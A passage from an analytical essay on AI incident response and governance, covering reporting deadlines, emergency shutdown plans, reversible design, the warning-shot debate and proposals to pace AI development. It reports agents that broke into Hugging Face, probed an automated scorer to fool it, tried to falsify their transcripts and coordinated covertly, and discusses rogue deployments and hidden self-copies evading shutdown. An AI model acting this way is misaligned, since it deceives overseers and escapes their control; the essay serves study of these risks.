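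Legal steps can slow an agent that needs a bank to approve a large transfer or an official to register a sale. But the law is also slow for responders. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting deadlines. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A harm that doubled every 54 minutes, as the self-copying model did in Palisade's experiment, could double 26 times within California's limit. Companies can act before they report, but a government that learns of a fast incident only from the report will probably be too late to help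 contain it.

These obstacles give people time only if someone is watching. In Yudkowsky's example, the deaths are instantaneous but the preparations take time. A supplier who checked orders and noticed the strange one might have days to raise the alarm. An agent could also prepare quietly, like the spies in Mandiant's figures. For this kind of catastrophe, how early people can detect the preparations matters more than the speed of the final step.

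Some obstacles have already disappeared. An agent that takes over the software controlling a power station or a weapon doesn't need to order anything or persuade anyone. Engineers could put an obstacle back. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their permission, with the check built into the hardware so that software can't override it. People should also be able to shut down large power supplies by hand, and restarting them should require two people to prove their identity in person.

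The idea is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent attacker can't get around. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that, if this worked, it would also protect people from a superintelligent system controlled by a hostile government or a criminal. But defenders would have to find every way an AI system could permanently escape control. Gruetzemacher expects this to require many experts and constant updating, and doesn't know which organisation could manage it.

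The claim that a failure could become catastrophic before any response takes effect is stronger for some dangers than for others. Responders to an epidemic have weeks to act, though that may not be enough. If an agent publishes instructions for making a weapon, they have no time to act before the instructions are public, but someone still has to build the weapon before it can do harm.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

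Governments and companies have begun to plan for cases where prevention fails. Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, found that experts don't agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers agree on when to escalate an incident and practise doing so. They also want governments to track computing resources, protect employees who report dangers and consider making incident reports compulsory.

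Gruetzemacher's plan is more specific about containment. It separates accidental loss of control, in which systems interact too fast or become too entangled for people to manage, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately resists. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. Against an adversary, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The plan has three classes of severity:

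| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no effect on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against it |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination |
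| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Joint shutdowns in several countries, disconnection of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

An adversarial system could still be a threat after officials stop it, because it might have hidden copies of itself on people's phones and computers, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when officials relax. If they reconnect the networks without removing those copies, they face the same threat again. They could leave the networks off or replace the equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks they are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to existential.

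Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use a class of response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. This rule seems too permissive if officials are unsure whether the threat is real or whether the response would work. For a shutdown, let p be the probability that the threat is real, q the probability that the shutdown would stop it, H the harm this would prevent and C the harm the shutdown would cause. The shutdown is worthwhile on average only if p × q × H is greater than C. If officials think the threat is 50% likely to be real and the shutdown 20% likely to work, H must be more than ten times C.

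Finding out more would raise p but take time. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence and approval from the highest political level before a Class 2 shutdown, but acknowledges that high confidence may not come quickly, so the most extreme response is likely to be the slowest. The plan also leaves out detection and verification, and the boundaries between its classes are unclear. It gives little detail on how countries would coordinate, although a distributed AI system would probably cross borders.

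Practice could help people decide faster. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and participants had to work out what it meant and advise the president.

China has put AI security incidents in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want China to emphasise prevention, which they compare to choosing fire-resistant buildings over fire escapes. Under their proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and commit in advance to the precautions they would take if they found any.

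### The damage done by a last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and alone if a dangerous AI system had spread around the world. The paper covers shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

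An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and the control of power and water. It would probably be incomplete too, because the internet has many owners and many routes, and a capable AI system might find routes that people don't normally use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

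Nuclear explosions in space, set off to stop a rogue AI system, could do more damage to people than to the system. Buildings would shield many computers, while the loss of electrical power could cripple the response. Other countries might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. A specialised AI tool would do less damage if it worked, but nobody has built one. A tool independent enough to defeat the rogue system might also be hard to control.

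Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable and that preventing the situation is therefore essential. The analysis excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would do far less harm if responders acted before the system had spread. Planning with other countries beforehand would make more of these measures possible.

Emergency plans can reduce the damage, particularly with the reserves of food, medicine and power that Gruetzemacher recommends, but little here suggests that they make prevention less important. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

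### Designing actions that people can take back

Engineers can also change which harms are irreversible. They can release a system in stages, delay actions that cannot be undone, keep backups, and require separate approval for the most dangerous steps.

A staged release could have made the CrowdStrike outage much smaller. If the company had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and waited the 78 minutes it took to withdraw the update, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. However, staging delays the benefits of an update for everyone else, and it catches only faults that appear during the wait. A month-long trial of leaded petrol, for example, would have missed the harm lead does over years of exposure.

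A delay's effectiveness depends on its length. Suppose a company holds its agent's outgoing messages for D minutes, and the time it needs to notice and stop a faulty agent follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 33 minutes. The chance that the first harmful message gets out is e^(−D/33). With a one-hour hold, the chance is 16%, and each additional 76 minutes divides it by ten. A hold of a few hours would be tolerable for a newsletter but unworkable for a customer-service agent. A hold also wouldn't stop a message that nobody would ever have recognised as harmful, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

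Backups make deletion reversible if the agent can't reach them. One of the coding agents tested with a gate found an administrator's credential in a backup file, so a careless backup can create a new danger. Keeping copies of deleted patient records helps protect a hospital from accidental deletion, but each copy could also be stolen or leaked, and a leak or theft can't be reversed.

Under separate approval, neither the agent nor the person who started it can authorise an irreversible step alone. In Hossain's experiment, reviewers with the best display approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of harmless ones. If two such reviewers judged each request independently and both had to approve it, they would let through about 6% of the unsafe requests but only 74% of the harmless ones. In practice, the same misleading request might fool both. Because reviewers tire, companies would have to reserve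 separate approval for a few actions, such as publishing a model's weights or permanently erasing a database.

Safeguards also need a safe state to fall back on. Gruetzemacher proposes that a circuit breaker disconnect the system by default if the breaker has been tampered with, and that systems restart in a limited "safe mode" while people check them. These measures suit a data centre, where an unnecessary stop costs money, but not a ventilator, which has to keep running.

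Delaying an action is safe only if doing nothing in the meantime is safe. A Patriot crew that waits for a second opinion may lose the chance to stop a real missile, and a surgical robot can't pause indefinitely in the middle of an operation. In such cases both acting and waiting can cause irreversible harm, so designers have to rely more on testing and training beforehand.

Some actions can't be taken in stages. A developer can't test the effects of publishing a model's weights by publishing 1% of them, although it can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw it. A small release also wouldn't help with a system so capable that one copy could cause a catastrophe. Bainbridge's last resort for industrial plants would apply to such a system, and nobody should build it.

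## Learning from one incident before the next

In the long run, incident response depends on people learning from small failures how to prevent larger ones. Even a team that contains every incident will fall behind if new systems introduce worse kinds of failure faster than the team can learn to prevent them.

### Learning by deployment

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed the rule that nobody should try anything new without proof that it is harmless. People can imagine many dangers but rarely know which are real, so under this rule they would spend heavily guarding against the wrong ones. They would also miss improvements in safety, since nobody can learn how well a vaccine works without giving it to someone. Wildavsky accepted that prevention makes sense when people understand a danger well and can predict it. Otherwise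 he preferred many small trials whose errors people could survive and learn from.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for releasing its models in steps, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that it can't foresee in the lab every way people will use or abuse a model, so it has to learn from real use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual releases also give the public and governments time to adapt.

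The argument works only if errors stay small, visible and informative. An error that nobody can undo may do more harm than any lesson could make up for, and people learn nothing from an error that nobody sees. If they see an error but can't explain it, they learn only to avoid that particular case.

Errors by AI models may be especially hard to learn from. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this case in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers identified the probable cause as a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. They understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could fix it, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour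 becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

Developers can sometimes trace a fault to training even if they can't trace it inside the model. In its post-mortem on GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many lessons of the July attack on Hugging Face didn't require looking inside a model either. For example, a shared service let agents reach the internet, and an alert didn't wake anyone.

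The July attack also fits the theory of iterative deployment badly because the agents came from internal tests. A company that is cautious about releases can still have a serious incident before any release. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026 that they had paid too little attention to this kind of risk and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

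### The dispute over warning shots

Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the July 2026 attack supports their view that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to respond. The agents' misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and the public reacted fiercely even though it did little damage. On this view, the attack gave people an early enough warning to act on. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is an open question whether companies will change their behaviour in response, and they accept the outcome as a test of their theory.

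Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, drew a more worrying lesson in August. The agents already had a general method for finding the answers to their tests. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this only on their second-to-last day.

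The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but people read the same transcripts. Cotra argues that agents with the same skills could try to deceive people instead, and might then be much harder to catch. She expects that by early 2027 the best agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies of an agent keep running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. These copies could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models. The company might also play down what it found. So Cotra isn't sure people will get another warning as clear as the July attack before it is too late.

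Rogue copies inside one company would still be a long way from controlling a country, and people might notice them at any step in between. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear extinction from AI, most think the extreme risks are years away. But Cotra's argument about concealment doesn't depend on her dates, only on agents getting better at hiding faster than companies get better at detecting them.

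Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning would help much. They expect that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they should hurry to build better defences against pandemics.

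Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. They argue that even a small chance of a laboratory origin should have led governments to ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, but by August 2025 that research was continuing largely unchecked. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a shock can produce a strong but misdirected response, as when the United States invaded Iraq after the attacks of September 11. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government and used the attacks as a reason.

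They described the world's reaction to earlier signs of AI misbehaviour as "a collective shrug". That was a fairer description in 2025 than it is now. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its documented work on safety and alignment, measured in weeks of staff time, rose 77% between January and September, and that growth accelerated significantly after the July attack. But these figures measure effort rather than results, and OpenAI's staff were already making an effort in the two months before the attack.

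### Evidence that would separate these views

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, people should keep discovering misbehaviour early, while it does little harm, even as agents improve. Cotra's view implies that people should increasingly discover it late, by accident or through outsiders. A year with no reported misbehaviour would fit both views, because it could mean either that there was none or that nobody detected it.

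Companies could get better evidence by planting incidents. One team would build agents that try to hide a forbidden activity, and another would try to find those agents without knowing when or where they were running. Cotra's worry would look weaker if the searchers' success rate held up from one generation of models to the next. If the rate fell, finding no real incidents would be only weak evidence that none had happened.

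Two teams could also estimate how many incidents they have missed by searching the same logs separately and comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, of which the teams have found 50. If only six were on both lists, the estimate would be 200, and the teams would have missed about two thirds of them. The method assumes that each team's chance of finding an incident doesn't depend on whether the other found it. An agent that hides well probably hides from both teams, so the true number could be higher than the estimate.

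Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI incidents teach little can also be tested. After an incident, a company could use its explanation to predict where else the model will misbehave, and then check. Accurate predictions would show that the company had learned something general. If the same behaviour keeps returning in situations the company thought it had fixed, that would support the claim. OpenAI's agents kept building new message boards between May and July, after staff had noticed the first one. This is evidence for the claim, but OpenAI hadn't yet made a serious attempt to stop the agents.

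### Task length and the speed of institutions

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, double about every 3.6 months. Recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

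At that pace, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t / 3.6) in t months, or about ten in a year. The table shows how much it would grow in the time people have needed to investigate incidents and change rules, including in finance and aviation.

| What people did | Time taken | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Connected the agents' first note at OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face | 69 days | 1.5 times |
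| Published an independent investigation after the attack ended | About 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Published the regulators' joint report on the Flash Crash | Nearly 5 months | 2.5 times |
| Brought New York's AI safety law into force after the governor signed it | About 1 year | 10 times |
| Completed a typical US investigation of an air crash | 1 to 2 years | 10 to 100 times |
| Replaced the first single-stock trading pauses with Limit Up/Limit Down after the Flash Crash | 35 months | About 800 times |

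People can make simple fixes quickly. The first single-stock trading pauses began about five weeks after the Flash Crash, and OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the July attack. Thorough investigations and permanent rules take much longer. In aviation, this delay does little harm because mostly the same aircraft are still flying when investigators finish. An AI model would probably be out of use by the end of an equally long investigation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI advances "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly".

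The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would mean that horizons grow about eight to 13 times a year. The horizons were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

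A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tasks make AI models look more capable than they are, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real work. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

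OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of METR's trend. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 35% of tasks twice that long. So the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled. Even if the doubling time is seven months, task length would grow more than tenfold in the two years that a long air-crash investigation can take.

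Lessons from earlier incidents can become obsolete as agents take on longer tasks, even though longer tasks don't make a system proportionally more dangerous. A reviewer who has learned to spot trouble in an hour's work may miss it when an agent spreads the same activity over a week.

### Reporting deadlines

Governments have begun to require companies to report serious AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them without undue delay, and its voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports.

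| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Yes |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |
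| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Yes, since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Yes, since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the detection delay. Even a 24-hour deadline is too long to help contain an event like CrowdStrike's faulty update, which was over in 78 minutes.

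Reports can still help people coordinate. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew only part of what had happened. If both had reported promptly to the same office, someone there might have put the parts together. An office that receives many reports could also warn other companies to search their logs for the same behaviour.

This works only if the law covers the incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. California might therefore have had no right to a report on the attack, even though it was the clearest warning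 so far.

Public databases have a wider scope but less information. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies mostly on news reports, so it misses incidents that companies keep quiet or never notice. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists are more interested in it. Aviation regulators can divide accidents by hours flown, but nobody publishes a comparable count of how much work AI agents do, so the database can't show whether agents are becoming safer for each hour they run.

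### A proposal for emergency powers

In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) suggests a stronger system for the United States, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a national security case, a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm.

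Suppose a company claims that its model can't help an ordinary programmer attack the power grid, then finds someone using the model to plan an attack on a substation. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack never took place. Nuclear regulators already require this kind of report. In 2024 a US plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

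The agency could then coordinate containment across companies and other parts of government, using emergency powers if necessary. Afterwards, it could investigate the model and the company's documents, and order every relevant developer to fix the weakness it found. This could make other companies safer without each having its own incident first.

Ortega gives examples of how fast governments have responded to emergencies. US officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours, and Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the accident at Three Mile Island. A government response within an hour could have helped during OpenAI's July incidents, which lasted days, but it would have come far too late for the Slammer worm, which infected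 most vulnerable machines in ten minutes.

The proposal has some gaps. A company could avoid reports by claiming very little, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release. Investigators also can't reliably find out why a model produced a particular output, which is the weakness Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Finally, the rules would cover only publicly released models. The July agents came from internal tests, so a government would have to extend the rules to cover the next attack of that kind.

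### Slowing development

If people can't learn faster, slowing the arrival of new systems could give them more time. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that governments would be able to slow it, which nobody can do at present.

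In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by calling for a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did so because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what more capable agents might do. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that month asked the companies to agree on a pacing plan that outsiders could verify.

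In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. As described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. A separate rule would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

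The wait would probably delay development by less time than it gives people to study a model. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months. If all work stopped for 90 days, the interval would grow to nine months, but the company could keep building the next model with the old one's help. Mother Jones reports that METR estimated development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. If the older model can provide most of that help, the company will lose little speed.

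Whether 60 days is long enough to study a model depends on how quickly people notice problems. If a 60-day wait had begun on May 12, when an OpenAI agent left its first note for other agents, it would have ended on July 11, the day the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't learn of its part in the attack until July 20. A 90-day wait would still have been in effect then, ending on August 10. Neither wait would have prevented the attack, because the proposal restricts using a model for research and development, not testing it.

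### Objections to a waiting period

Some critics see the plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for the November proposal. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar charge from Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company. Le Pogam argued that leading companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, and that nobody had explained how to keep the regulator honest.

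The charge is plausible, since Anthropic became a listed company 11 days before Amodei published the plan. But the law would apply only to frontier companies, so at first most of the cost would fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for the opposite. Still, a challenger that caught up would face rules its rivals had helped write, which is a good reason for others to draft them.

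Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is really waiting. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Independent evaluators inside the company could help. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it removed the most important evidence from METR's published report on Anthropic's pace of development, citing trade secrets. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits and outside testing but worries that companies could satisfy them without becoming safer.

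The law would also need measurements that don't exist yet. Amodei gives no figures for the capability levels at which a company would have to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same weakness in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, where the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors were far less developed than the section on overriding state laws.

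Any delay gives competitors time to catch up. Amodei thinks leading US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day delay could use up a quarter to half of that lead, and the loss would recur with each new model. An agreement with China would avoid this, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". A wait that only slightly slows a company would take away little of its lead, so this objection is stronger against the limits on training than against the 60 to 90 days.

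Others think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers can't learn what is wrong with a model by watching it fail, watching for another 90 days will not help much. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

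Wildavsky would probably have objected that delay also causes deaths. Amodei takes this seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The waiting period would cause fewer of these deaths than a general pause, because doctors and scientists could use a new model while its developer waited to build the next one.
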